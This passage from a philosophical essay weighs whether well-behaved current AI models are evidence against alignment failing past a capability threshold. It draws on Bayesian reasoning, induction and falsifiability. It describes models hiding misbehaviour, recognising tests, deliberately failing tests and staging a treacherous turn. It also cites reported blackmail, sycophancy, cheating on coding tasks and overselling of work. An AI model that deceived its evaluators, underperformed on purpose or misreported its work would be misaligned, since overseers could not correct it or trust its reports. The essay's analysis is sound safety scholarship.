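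Falk and colleagues also mention that a searcher may open the right drawer and miss the letter. A model past the threshold might similarly hide its failure, for instance because it recognises tests. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone would have noticed a failure by level five, then five apparently good levels lower the credence in a threshold from 0.6 to 0.53, a much smaller drop than before. But the same assumption implies an 18% chance that models have already passed the threshold unnoticed. A pessimist who relies on concealment to justify a small update must therefore take seriously the possibility that the danger is already here, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that current models aren't capable enough.

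### Having it both ways

Yudkowsky himself argued against counting every outcome as support for a theory in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the logic of their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to look virtuous. Each trial used only half of this reasoning, so it was obvious only to someone who heard many trials, as Spee did, that either kind of life would count as proof.

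Probability theory rules it out. Write H for the hypothesis and E for a possible observation. Then:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A person's present credence is thus an average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. If seeing E would raise it, not seeing E must lower it, because the average has to equal the present credence. In the ten-level example, the person starts at 0.6. They see a 30% chance of a failure by level five, which would raise their credence to 1, and a 70% chance of no failure, which would lower it to 0.43. The weighted average of these is 0.6.

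LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that the two shifts can be very unequal. Suppose someone gives the threshold hypothesis even odds and plans to test a model for a serious kind of misbehaviour. They think the test has a 5% chance of finding it if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises their credence from 0.5 to about 0.83. Not finding it has a ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and lowers their credence to about 0.49. The large rise and the small fall balance on average because the rise has only a 3% chance of happening.

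This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a respectable reason to weight incidents of misbehaviour more heavily than clean tests. They could treat an incident as strong support for the hypothesis and still barely lower their credence when a model behaves well. But they can't treat incidents as support and good behaviour as no evidence. If the likelihood ratio for good behaviour is exactly 1, the ratio for misbehaviour must be exactly 1 too, and then the incidents don't support the hypothesis. "Not evidence either way" is acceptable as an approximation for very weak evidence, but not as an exact claim by anyone who also cites blackmail by chatbots in support of the hypothesis.

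Very small reductions in credence also add up. If the tests in this example were independent, ten clean results would lower a credence of 0.5 to 0.40, twenty to 0.30 and fifty to 0.11. Real tests are far from independent. Fifty tests of one model, or of several models trained in much the same way, may all come out clean for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one test. So the good results since 2022 together deserve more weight than any one of them, but much less than their number suggests.

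The same principle limits how people can expect their own opinions to change. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied it to people who dismiss the risk from AI. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, so a person who puts AI doom at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever put it at 2%. Likewise, a pessimist who gives lasting alignment a 5% chance, but fully expects several more years of well-behaved models to raise that to 10%, should already be above 5%.

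### Absence of evidence

If observing something would be evidence for a hypothesis, not observing it is evidence against that hypothesis, despite the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That evidence may be extremely weak, however. In a passage quoted on Econlib, an economics site, Yudkowsky explains that its strength depends on how likely the cause was to produce the observation. His example is gaps in the fossil record, which are weak evidence because fossils rarely form.

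The philosopher Elliott Sober also uses fossils as a central example in a 2009 paper on the slogan, where he measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intermediate form certainly once lived if two species share an ancestor, and that there is a 50% chance one did if they don't. If a form that lived has a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that somebody finds, then finding nothing is 99% likely with a shared ancestor and 99.5% likely without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.995, so the missing fossil is almost no evidence against a shared ancestor. If the chance of a find were 90%, finding nothing would be 10% likely with a shared ancestor and 55% likely without one. The ratio would be 0.18, and the missing fossil would be substantial evidence against a shared ancestor.

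Failing to observe something can therefore be weak evidence against a hypothesis, either because nobody looked properly or because the hypothesis never made the observation likely. The second reason matters more for current language models. Millions of people use them and specialists try hard to make them misbehave, so open plotting would probably have come to light. But a pessimist who thought there was only a 2% chance that models at this level would plot against people learns little from finding that they don't. Even if the search was perfect and the rival hypothesis made plotting impossible, the likelihood ratio of the pessimist's hypothesis to its rival would be 0.98.

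Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, read the pessimists' theory as predicting visible plots already, so they count the same clean record as strong evidence against it. The two sides largely agree about what models have done but disagree about what the theory predicted at this level of capability. Forecasts written at the time are a much better guide to that than either side's memory, so Soares's written prediction of a false sense of security supports his side.

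Current models also behave less well than talk of good behaviour suggests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, says that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is evidence against the claim that alignment is already solved. It supports the threshold hypothesis only if such sloppiness is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival, and a rival on which training is imperfect but improving would also predict plenty of it. People on both sides should decide whether sloppiness counts as evidence before they look at the next model. Otherwise a pessimist can cite it when it appears and dismiss its absence as irrelevant.

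### Which observations people get to see

The weight of an observation also depends on how it was made. Sober discusses a person who nets fifty fish from a lake, all more than ten inches long. The holes in the net are big enough for small fish to escape, so it would have brought up only long fish whatever the lake contained. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the catch is not evidence that the lake has no small fish.

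Reports of misbehaviour are also subject to selection. The likelihood ratio of 5 in the earlier example was for misbehaviour in a single test. Suppose a team runs 500 independent tests of this kind and publishes only the worst result. It is practically certain to find at least one case of misbehaviour if the threshold hypothesis is true, and 99.3% likely to find one if it is false. The ratio drops to about 1.01, so an alarming transcript is almost no evidence for the hypothesis. The full count would be much stronger evidence, since the team should expect about 25 bad results if the hypothesis is true and about 5 if it is false.

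Evidence of good behaviour is also filtered, because developers test models before releasing them and train away much of the bad behaviour they find, as Anthropic did with blackmail. A released model will therefore tend to pass its developer's tests whether its good behaviour is deep or shallow. Critics can find better evidence in how models act in situations that developers neither trained for nor checked.

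One filter on the evidence is unavoidable, because people can't observe a world in which AI has already killed them. Some might conclude that the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence at all, because survivors were bound to observe it. Philosophers have argued over a similar case, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. Sober once held that the prisoner couldn't treat his survival as evidence that they meant to miss, since he could not have observed anything else. Jonathan Weisberg objected, in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), that this would rule out plainly correct inferences, and that Sober had used the wrong background facts to calculate the likelihoods. Sober later gave up part of his position.

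Weisberg's side of the argument is more convincing, and it carries over to AI. The prisoner knew he was alive before the shots, but that didn't guarantee he would be alive after them. Likewise, people who were alive when a new model came out had no guarantee of surviving it if they thought it might be past the threshold. Their survival is evidence that the model wasn't past the threshold, or that there is no threshold. In the ten-level example, the fall from 0.6 to 0.43 is therefore correct even if a failure at any of the first five levels would have killed everyone.

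## Whether good behaviour can be projected past the threshold

Applying Bayes's rule requires starting credences, including a credence that alignment will hold at levels of capability nobody has seen. That credence depends partly on how far people can justifiably project good behaviour from current models to more capable ones. Such projection is a form of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to the deferral reply, current models do behave well, but nobody can justifiably project this past the critical threshold. To judge whether that is reasonable, it helps to know what justifies projecting any pattern.

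### A fund that has always paid

Eliezer Yudkowsky's five stages of AI development come from a 2024 dialogue that is mostly about an investment fund. In the dialogue, everyone who withdrew their money from Bernie Bankman's company after two years got back 144% of it. The company is called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so the payments last only as long as enough new money comes in. The company's Spokesperson tells the audience to ignore elaborate theories about Bankman's motives. He says future investors will get 144% because past investors did, and he calls this prediction empirical because he thinks it rests on observation alone.

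A character called the Epistemologist replies that no prediction rests on observation alone. People have observed that past investors got back 144% of their money. They haven't observed that the next investors will, or that the one fact leads to the other. Anyone who predicts future payments from past ones relies on a theory, whether or not they state it. One theory is that Bankman invests well and makes 20% a year, which compounds to 44% over two years. Another is that he pays old investors with some of the money from new ones. Both theories predict the payments so far. Bankman's honesty is a latent variable, which people can only infer from its effects, so nobody has observed either that he is honest or that he is scheming.

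The Spokesperson asks why a greedy man would give money back. The Epistemologist answers that he does it to attract more money, and to keep his friends and his comfortable place in society. Because early payments are part of how the fraud works, a fraudster is about as likely to make them as an honest manager, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The Scientist, a more thoughtful character, still feels that expecting the pattern to continue takes fewer assumptions than expecting it to break. The Epistemologist asks whether Bankman will then multiply money by 1.2 every year until the end of the universe. (At that rate, $1,000 becomes about $83 billion in a century.) The Scientist retreats to saying that the payments happened in a particular social and economic context, and that people shouldn't project them outside it, for instance to the aftermath of a nuclear war.

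But the Epistemologist can talk about contexts too. Frauds often have a phase in which the operator builds trust before he takes the money, and the Epistemologist can say that all the payments so far belong to that phase. The Scientist suggests sticking to the obvious context. The Epistemologist points out that a troll could say all measurements of the electron's mass were made before 2025 and so show nothing about later electrons. The Scientist then suggests allowing only contexts that well-observed theories support. Yet he expects Bankman's returns to stop once all the protons in the universe have decayed, and nobody has seen a proton decay. The Epistemologist concludes that every notion of a context depends on theory.

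"Below the critical threshold" is a context in this sense, so critics can't dismiss it merely because it limits what the evidence covers, since their own projections have limits too. Presumably none of them expects a model to stay helpful after a terrorist group has retrained it. But this argument applies equally to any boundary, so it doesn't support the pessimists' boundary over anyone else's.

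The Epistemologist has separate reasons to distrust Bankman. Reliable returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to achieve. People who pay out a little now to collect more later are a familiar type, and many of them began with an honest plan that failed. He says that when two theories fit the same narrow set of facts, people have to ask which kind of creature is more common in their world. He accepts simple projection for the mass of an electron, because an electron has no known parts and there is no other relevant evidence about its mass. Funds and AI models, however, have complex internal workings that are relevant to what they will do next.

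The analogy is weakest here, because investors know of many Ponzi schemes that collapsed, while nobody knows of a superintelligence that turned on its makers. The Epistemologist's lesson for AI is therefore only that both sides have to argue about how trained systems work, since neither can settle the question by appealing to a rule of reasoning.

Some readers objected that nobody argues like the Spokesperson. One of them, who later reviewed the dialogue, looked for examples from 2024 and found none. The nearest candidate was the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2015 remark that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and even that allows for killer robots one day. Another reader suggested the essay by Barnett and colleagues, but the reviewer answered that it makes a quite different argument. It argues that if AIs had alien drives, their misbehaviour should look alien,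 and reports that it mostly looks human. A lecture about latent variables does not answer that argument. The reviewer thought a better reply would be that an alien trying to persuade or threaten people would do so in human terms, or that some of the misbehaviour is rather alien.

The objection is mostly right. Barnett and colleagues contrast "direct evidence" from everyday use with a "theoretical connection" between evolution and AI training. They sound a little like the Spokesperson here, because everyday use is direct evidence only about the models in use. But they also have a theory of why training gives developers roughly what they train for, which the dialogue doesn't address.

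### The chicken and the emerald

The best-known warning against simple projection is in Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912), where a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Yudkowsky's dialogue uses a turkey before Thanksgiving in the same way. Russell's point was that the chicken needed "more refined views" about how uniform nature is, not that the past is no guide to the future.

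For Russell, refining a view means replacing a rule that has exceptions with a law that has none. The rule that unsupported bodies fall has exceptions, such as balloons, but the laws of motion and gravity explain both why a stone falls and why a balloon rises. Similarly, a chicken that understood farming would have had one explanation for why the farmer feeds chickens and why he kills them. Pessimists claim to have a law of this kind for AI, in which the same facts about training explain both good behaviour now and bad behaviour later.

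Russell also stressed that a probability is always relative to some data. Someone who had seen many swans, all of them white, could soundly reason that all swans were probably white, but should have been less sure if they also knew that colour varies a lot within many animal species. Likewise, a person who knows only how models have behaved so far can reasonably expect more good behaviour. Pessimists claim that many different aims fit the training equally well and will lead to different behaviour later. If this were as well established as the variation in animal colour, it should make people much less confident. At present it has some support, but it is closer to a conjecture.

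The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green when examined before some future date and blue otherwise (Norton, 2003, *A Material Theory of Induction*). Suppose the date is 1 January 2040. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined in 2040 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. The observations fit both claims perfectly, so people must have some other reason for believing only that all emeralds are green.

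"Aligned until the threshold" looks similar to "grue". Every well-behaved model so far fits "aligned" and "aligned below the threshold and misaligned above it" equally well. If pessimists had simply made up the second description, we could ignore it as we ignore "grue".

John Norton's own theory gives a way to tell. Chemists conclude from some samples of bismuth melting at 271°C that all bismuth does, but nobody concludes from some samples of wax melting at 91°C that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of a chemical element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. (Sulphur is an exception among elements, because it comes in several forms with different melting points.) Norton concludes that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal pattern of reasoning, justify an induction.

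On this view, a description isn't faulty just because it includes a break. "Solid until 271°C" and "solid at any temperature" both fit every lump of bismuth at room temperature, but only the first is true. Chemists believe it because they have heated bismuth and understand what heat does to metals. Grue has neither kind of support, since nobody has found that a stone's colour depends on when someone first looks at it, and nothing is due to happen to emeralds in 2040.

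The prediction that a Ponzi scheme will collapse has both kinds of support. Many have collapsed, and the operator needs more and more new money to keep paying. "Aligned until the threshold" has a proposed mechanism but no cases above the threshold. In the shallow version of the hypothesis, more capability gives a model more options, some of which serve its aim at people's expense. It is therefore reasonable to expect behaviour to change at some level of capability, unlike with grue, where the change depends on an arbitrary date. It doesn't follow that the mechanism is strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Garriga-Alonso's rival mechanism, in which training on human text pulls models towards good goals, is just as intelligible.

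Weaker models provide some evidence that the pessimists' mechanism is real. One example is the chatbots that fed users' delusions, which pleased the users without helping them. Barnett and colleagues list other cases from Yudkowsky and Soares, including an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic and a version of Claude that regularly cheated on coding tasks. In such cases good behaviour broke down roughly where pessimists would expect. But people noticed these failures, and developers could work on them. They are better evidence that a trained aim can differ from the intended one than that the difference will stay harmless until a critical threshold and then be disastrous.

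Optimists also have a grue problem. They project the description "does what people want". Another description, "does what the people checking would approve of", fits nearly the same observations, because in most training and testing the checkers can tell a good result from a bad one. The two descriptions imply different behaviour when a model can do something harmful that its checkers would mistake for good work. Neither description is contrived, and training could plausibly produce either kind of model. More cases in which the checkers can judge the result won't help to decide between them. Cases in which a model could have fooled its checkers would help, provided somebody had another way of finding out whether it did.

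### Safer as it gets smarter

Projecting good behaviour past the threshold is hard even when a model has a shallow aim and nothing to hide. It is harder when a model deliberately hides its aims, because the model can then choose what people observe.

Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines how this projection could fail after decades of good results. AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, and engineers respond by building smarter systems. Cars then crash less often and military robots cause less collateral damage. People conclude, with statistics to support them, that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

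A research team then builds a system that may reach general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The system behaves well, and its behaviour improves as the team makes it more intelligent. Anyone who objects faces a history of false alarms, a clear trend in favour of smarter systems, a powerful industry and excellent test results. The team releases the system, with disastrous results.

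The statistics in this story are accurate, but they are about accidents. An accident happens when a system fails at what it is trying to do, so greater intelligence prevents accidents. It also makes a system with a harmful aim better at achieving that aim. While systems are too weak to do much harm on purpose, accidents cause nearly all the damage, so the trend looks reassuring. Bostrom says there is a pivot point beyond which greater intelligence makes a system with a harmful aim more dangerous.

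Today's record is somewhat better evidence than the one he imagined. Anthropic has nearly trained blackmail out of its models, and blackmail reflects what a model is willing to do. The decline is therefore a trend in models' inclinations as well as their competence, which makes critics more justified in projecting it past the threshold. That justification is much weaker if the models have learned to hide their inclinations.

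Bostrom's treacherous turn is the case in which hiding succeeds. Most obviously, an AI could plan to behave well while it builds up strength and then attack without warning, but Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept being shut down because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers examining it think they have learned something valuable and trust the next system more. On this account, even a model's willingness to be switched off doesn't show that it is safe.

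In another version, the AI has no early plan to deceive anyone. Suppose its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Its goal never changed, and its earlier good behaviour was sincere. The AI starts hiding something only if it has the idea before it is strong enough to carry it out. This version suits the deferral reply best because it explains why even a perfect search for hidden plots in a weak model would find none.

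In a definition that Norton takes from Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would have been very unlikely to pass had it been false. Replacing a lamp's bulb is a good test of whether the old one had burnt out, because a new bulb would rarely fix any other fault. Watching how a model behaves is a severe test of its good intentions only if a model with bad intentions would probably reveal them. A weak model probably would, but a more capable one might recognise the test and hide them. Leading models already often recognise tests, according to S.K. in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to Barnett and colleagues.

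### The comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the law lecturer John Danaher argues that Bostrom's reasoning resembles a well-known defence of belief in God. Danaher is sympathetic to worries about AI and says he wants to find and fix flaws in the argument behind them.

The defence answers the argument from evil. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow suffering only when some greater good required it. Yet some suffering seems to serve no purpose. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The argument is that since such suffering seems pointless, it probably is, and so God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from seeming pointless to being pointless. They say that people know of only some of the possible goods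 and evils and have no reason to think these are representative, so God may have reasons that people can't grasp.

Critics of AI doom rely on a similar step. They propose keeping an AI in a box, testing it repeatedly in realistic simulations, and releasing it if it always seems benevolent. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI could realise what the tests were for and pretend to be benevolent. Like the sceptical theist, he blocks the step from how things seem to how they are by appealing to a mind whose plans may be beyond our understanding. Danaher doubts whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, who raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI.

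Many philosophers think that the sceptical theists' defence has a serious drawback. A sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree must accept that, for all she knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. Her critics say that she therefore can't be confident that she ought to help, and that her scepticism should leave her morally paralysed. Her defenders deny this, and Danaher takes no side.

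Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar drawback, though it affects only people's dealings with AI. Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm before it was strong enough. There might be a brief moment between its first thought of deceiving people and its hiding that thought, but Bostrom believes it could hide the evidence quickly. In that case people can't trust an AI's apparent weakness any more than its apparent friendliness. Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, might already be dangerous and waiting to act.

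From here the argument can go two ways. Danaher's first option is to treat this consequence as a reductio, a proof that an idea is wrong because it leads to absurdity:

1. If an idea commits people to absurd beliefs, they should abandon or revise it.
2. The treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs.
3. So people should abandon or revise the treacherous turn.

He supports step 2 by pointing out that engineers constantly and successfully rely on induction about their AI systems. He also compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's scepticism about induction, limited to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes Hume's principle that unobserved instances "must resemble those, of which we have had experience", and explains his argument that no reasoning could support it. People still rightly expect the sun to rise tomorrow. If the reductio succeeds,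 AI may still be dangerous, but careful testing again provides some evidence about whether it is.

The other option is to accept that people may have no idea how a superintelligence would think, and that strategies that look outlandish to them might be natural for it. In that case, Bostrom isn't nearly worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned. Even great benefits from AI shouldn't reassure them, since they couldn't know whether the long-term result would be good. Danaher also notes that, for a theist, God made the whole world, so everything in it is some evidence of what God intends. People see an AI only in the artificial setting where it is confined, so they have less evidence of its intentions and more reason to be sceptical.

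Danaher doesn't choose between these options. The reductio seems weaker against the deferral reply than against a general suspicion of all AI. Someone who thinks deception starts at a definite level of ability can argue that Watson was far below it, citing both how IBM built Watson and how it performed. A sceptical theist can't draw such a line, because God's understanding exceeds people's in every case. But anyone who gives the deferral reply needs a way to tell whether a model has reached that level without relying on its test scores. If the model might be hiding its abilities, concluding from those scores that it isn't capable enough yet is also an inference from appearances.

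The comparison with Hume is less convincing. His doubts apply to every induction and give no particular reason to think that the sun won't rise. Bostrom describes an agent with a motive to look safe, so suspecting it is more like suspecting Bankman than like doubting that the sun will rise.

Sceptical theism, if it works, stops suffering from counting against God's existence, but it gives no reason to believe in God. Likewise, the treacherous turn can stop good behaviour from counting in an AI's favour, but it gives no reason to think the AI hostile. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a very capable new model is hostile, and that a hostile model would pass a set of friendliness tests 80% of the time while a friendly one would always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only to about 4%. The tests have done little to reassure this person, who was already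 confident and is now about 96% sure that the model is friendly. A pessimist who started at 90% would fall to about 88%. The two still disagree almost as much as before, and the treacherous turn gives no reason to prefer either starting estimate.

Danaher thinks the debate needs to settle how plausible a scenario must be before it is taken seriously. More facts about AI may not settle this. Daniel Steel's *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a critique of Norton's theory, argues that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about the proper standards and aims of reasoning, and the dispute over plausibility looks like an example. A 4% credence that a model is hostile is alarmingly high for someone deciding whether to release it, even if it is low for someone asking what is true. A person can therefore think the threshold hypothesis is probably false and still want developers to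 act as if it might be true.

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect accept the second option. According to S.K.'s summary of the last chapters of their book, they call for international coordination to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. This makes their position consistent but adds no new evidence for it.

### The colleague's cookies

Barnett and colleagues also make the charge of absurdity with their everyday example of the homemade cookies. They quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's claim to be friendly is weak evidence, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it said that sort of thing. Yudkowsky and Soares add that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy acting nice, and that most of those goals lead to disaster if the AI pursues them hard enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say the same about anyone, and could even say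 that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous, yet nobody sensible suspects a coworker of poisoning the office on those grounds.

The example is a good reply to the argument from the number of possible goals. Counting goals gives probabilities only if each goal is equally likely, and among people kindness is far more common than a wish to poison the office. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his dialogue when he tells people to ask which kinds of creature are common. To apply this point to AI, he and Soares need to show which goals training tends to produce.

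But eating the cookies is reasonable because poisoners are rare, not because bringing cookies is evidence of good intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one colleague in ten million wants to poison the office and is certain to bring cookies this month, while an ordinary colleague has a 5% chance of bringing some. A poisoner is then twenty times as likely to bring cookies as an ordinary colleague, but the chance that someone who brings them is a poisoner is still only about one in 500,000. The friendly gesture has slightly raised the risk, yet eating the cookies is still sensible. Strong background knowledge can therefore make trust reasonable even if the friendly behaviour itself is worthless as evidence.

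People have a lot of background knowledge about colleagues. They know that almost everyone wants company and approval, that almost nobody wants to kill the people they work with, and that killers usually go to prison. They may have known this colleague for years and seen how he acts when he thinks nobody is looking. They also know he will be about as powerful next year as he is now. Nobody trained him to bring cookies. If his employer had adjusted his brain thousands of times until he brought them reliably, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of his character.

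Some of this carries over to language models. They rarely cause serious harm relative to how much people use them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can therefore rely on a large record of similar requests, much as an office worker can rely on a long history of harmless baking. That record supports trusting current models with the kinds of tasks people already give them.

What people know about human motives is harder to carry over. Barnett and colleagues argue that training a network is more like raising a person than like evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of the information in a brain, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They point out that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

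S.K. answers that the rule fails for extramarital sex, which has been common in societies that condemned it. The objection is fair, but it answers only part of the argument. Most people in those societies did learn the prohibition, and many broke it when they were tempted and thought they could get away with it. If training works like an upbringing, it may teach a model the right values without ensuring that the model acts on them when it has a strong reason to ignore them and little chance of being caught. S.K. also notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity now would gain nothing by it. Its restraint has therefore not been tested by a real opportunity to benefit from misbehaving.

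A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues goes further. Suppose a person can describe a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, and current models only lack the ability to carry it out. The commenter thinks this is enough reason to worry about more capable models. It is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't make the deception likely, just as nearly all cookies are safe even though anyone can describe a way to poison them.

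Danaher exempts human friends from his comparison because, on Bostrom's view, an AI could keep up a deception for much longer than a typical person. But trust in people has limits that don't depend on their skill at deceiving. Someone who trusts a colleague enough to eat his cookies wouldn't, on that basis, give him sole control of the company's bank accounts, let alone an army. Banks employ auditors, and countries limit their leaders' powers, because decent behaviour in a minor job is only moderate evidence of what someone will do with great power. Another commenter in the same discussion said that a human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because they would have preferences other people don't share. So even if models had thoroughly human drives, as Barnett and colleagues think, what people know about humans would not justify trusting a model with the power to defeat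 everyone. It wouldn't justify expecting treachery either, since most people who are given more responsibility don't betray those who gave it to them.

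## Whether the hypothesis is untestable until catastrophe

If the good behaviour of current models can't show what happens past the critical threshold, people need another way to find out whether the threshold hypothesis is true. Some critics say that there isn't one until it is too late to matter. Their charge has three premises:

1. Below the threshold, the hypothesis predicts nothing that its rivals don't also predict.
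2. Above the threshold, the result comes too late for anyone to use.
3. A hypothesis that makes no difference to any observation people can use is empirically idle, and they can ignore it.

Matthew Barnett made much of this case in 2024, in online comments on an announcement by MIRI. He understood several people there to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. His own estimate was below 20%. He complained that they rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. He argued that a model of reality that supports such sweeping claims should also support predictions that help other people check it. In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues grant that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions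 concern superintelligent AI, and they compare such theorising to theology.

Barnett and colleagues co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay opens by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest in being right is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it.

The critics also object in their essay that users rarely if ever catch models in the murderous plots the theory predicts. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory can't be tested before a catastrophe. If the theory does predict such plots, it is testable and has done badly. If no available observation can count against it, the experience of millions of users can't either. The critics could reply that pessimists made the prediction and later withdrew it, but they would then need to show what the pessimists had predicted.

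### Swans and the second coming

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that evidence could ever support a theory by induction. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* describes Popper's alternative, in which scientists propose theories, test their predictions, and discard those whose predictions fail. On this view, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would contradict it. No number of white swans would contradict "At least one swan isn't white", since there may be a black one that nobody has seen, so that claim fails the standard.

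The threshold hypothesis holds that alignment fails at some level of capability. One failure would prove it, but no number of well-behaved models could refute it, because higher levels would remain untested. The optimistic claim that alignment holds at every level is like "all swans are white", since a single counterexample would refute it. Taken literally, Popper's criterion therefore counts only the optimistic claim as scientific.

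This victory means little, because it depends on the wording. One aligned superintelligence would refute a pessimist who says that alignment will fail before AI reaches superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2017) coined the term "vulgopopperian" for people who use the swan example to put the whole burden of proof on whichever side they dislike. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg had argued that people could assume superintelligence was out of reach until somebody built one. Haggstrom imagined an opponent who assumed it was within reach until somebody proved that an obstacle ruled it out. He thought both demands were arbitrary and that people should treat the two hypotheses evenly.

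Similar demands would be just as arbitrary in the alignment debate, whether a critic assumed that alignment lasts until somebody produces a hostile superintelligence or a pessimist assumed that it fails until somebody proves that training draws models towards good goals. Barnett didn't quite make the critic's mistake in 2024, because he cited the good record of past technologies as a separate reason for starting with a low credence in doom. Soares comes closer to the pessimist's mistake when he dismisses plans that don't expect a sharp left turn as assuming the hard problem away.

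Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, told Barnett that falsifiability is symmetric. He took "X is unfalsifiable" to mean that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, so Y must be unfalsifiable too. He thought it fairer to say that MIRI's theories and the optimists' theories make the same predictions until it is basically too late, which is unfortunate for humanity but doesn't make either side's theories less plausible.

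Another commenter, Martin Randall, disagreed and gave the example of the claim that Jesus will come again. If Jesus appears tomorrow, the claim is true and its denial is false, but if he doesn't, neither is refuted. So only the denial can be falsified within a finite period. Randall preferred the standard definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if an empirical test could logically contradict it, and he thought Barnett had used the word in that sense.

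Kokotajlo replied that a believer must give some small probability to a second coming tomorrow, while a disbeliever gives it practically none. Each uneventful day is then slight evidence against the belief, and enough of them would come close to refuting it. He also thought it was too strict to require that an observation logically contradict a theory. Leading cosmological theories allow a tiny chance that stray particles will form a brain with false memories. Such a brain could have any experience at all, so no observation strictly contradicts these theories. Randall answered that scientists can include the assumption that they aren't such brains.

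Kokotajlo's definition is more useful for working out credences. His uneventful days are like the capability levels that models pass without a failure, each of which should slightly lower a credence in the threshold hypothesis. But Randall noticed a weakness in claims that have no deadline. Each new model that doesn't fail is only weak evidence against alignment failing at some unspecified level, just as each uneventful day is only weak evidence against the second coming happening at some unspecified time. A pessimist can reduce this weakness by committing to a range of levels.

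Being easy to refute doesn't make a theory credible before it is tested. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, the Spokesperson boasts that his forecast is bold and falsifiable because he promises that every investor will get 144% back. Another character warns only that the fund might collapse in the next two years or might last longer, and the Spokesperson calls this unfalsifiable.

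Being easier to refute does not make a theory more credible before any tests. Yudkowsky's essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* considers the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 95% of the time. On this hypothesis, about one toss in twenty lands tails, so a single tail is no reason to abandon it. A single tail would refute the bolder theory that the coin always lands heads, but that theory gains credibility only by surviving tests. Twenty heads in a row would shift the odds in its favour, relative to the 95% hypothesis, by a factor of 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8.

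### Untestable for whom, and until when

Popper proposed falsifiability as a test of whether a theory is scientific, not whether it is true. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that it has never worked even for that purpose. Yet people often treat "unfalsifiable" as if it meant "false". To show why this is a mistake, Vojtech Kovarik, who studies how pursuing a goal too hard can end in catastrophe, asked other researchers for theories that are now known to be true but that people in other circumstances would have found implausible and impossible to test.

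One answer to the question of testability used an example from the far future. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have faded from view, and all the matter astronomers can see will be in a single lump. The theory that there are billions of other galaxies will be true, but it will look false, and those astronomers will be unable to test it even in principle.

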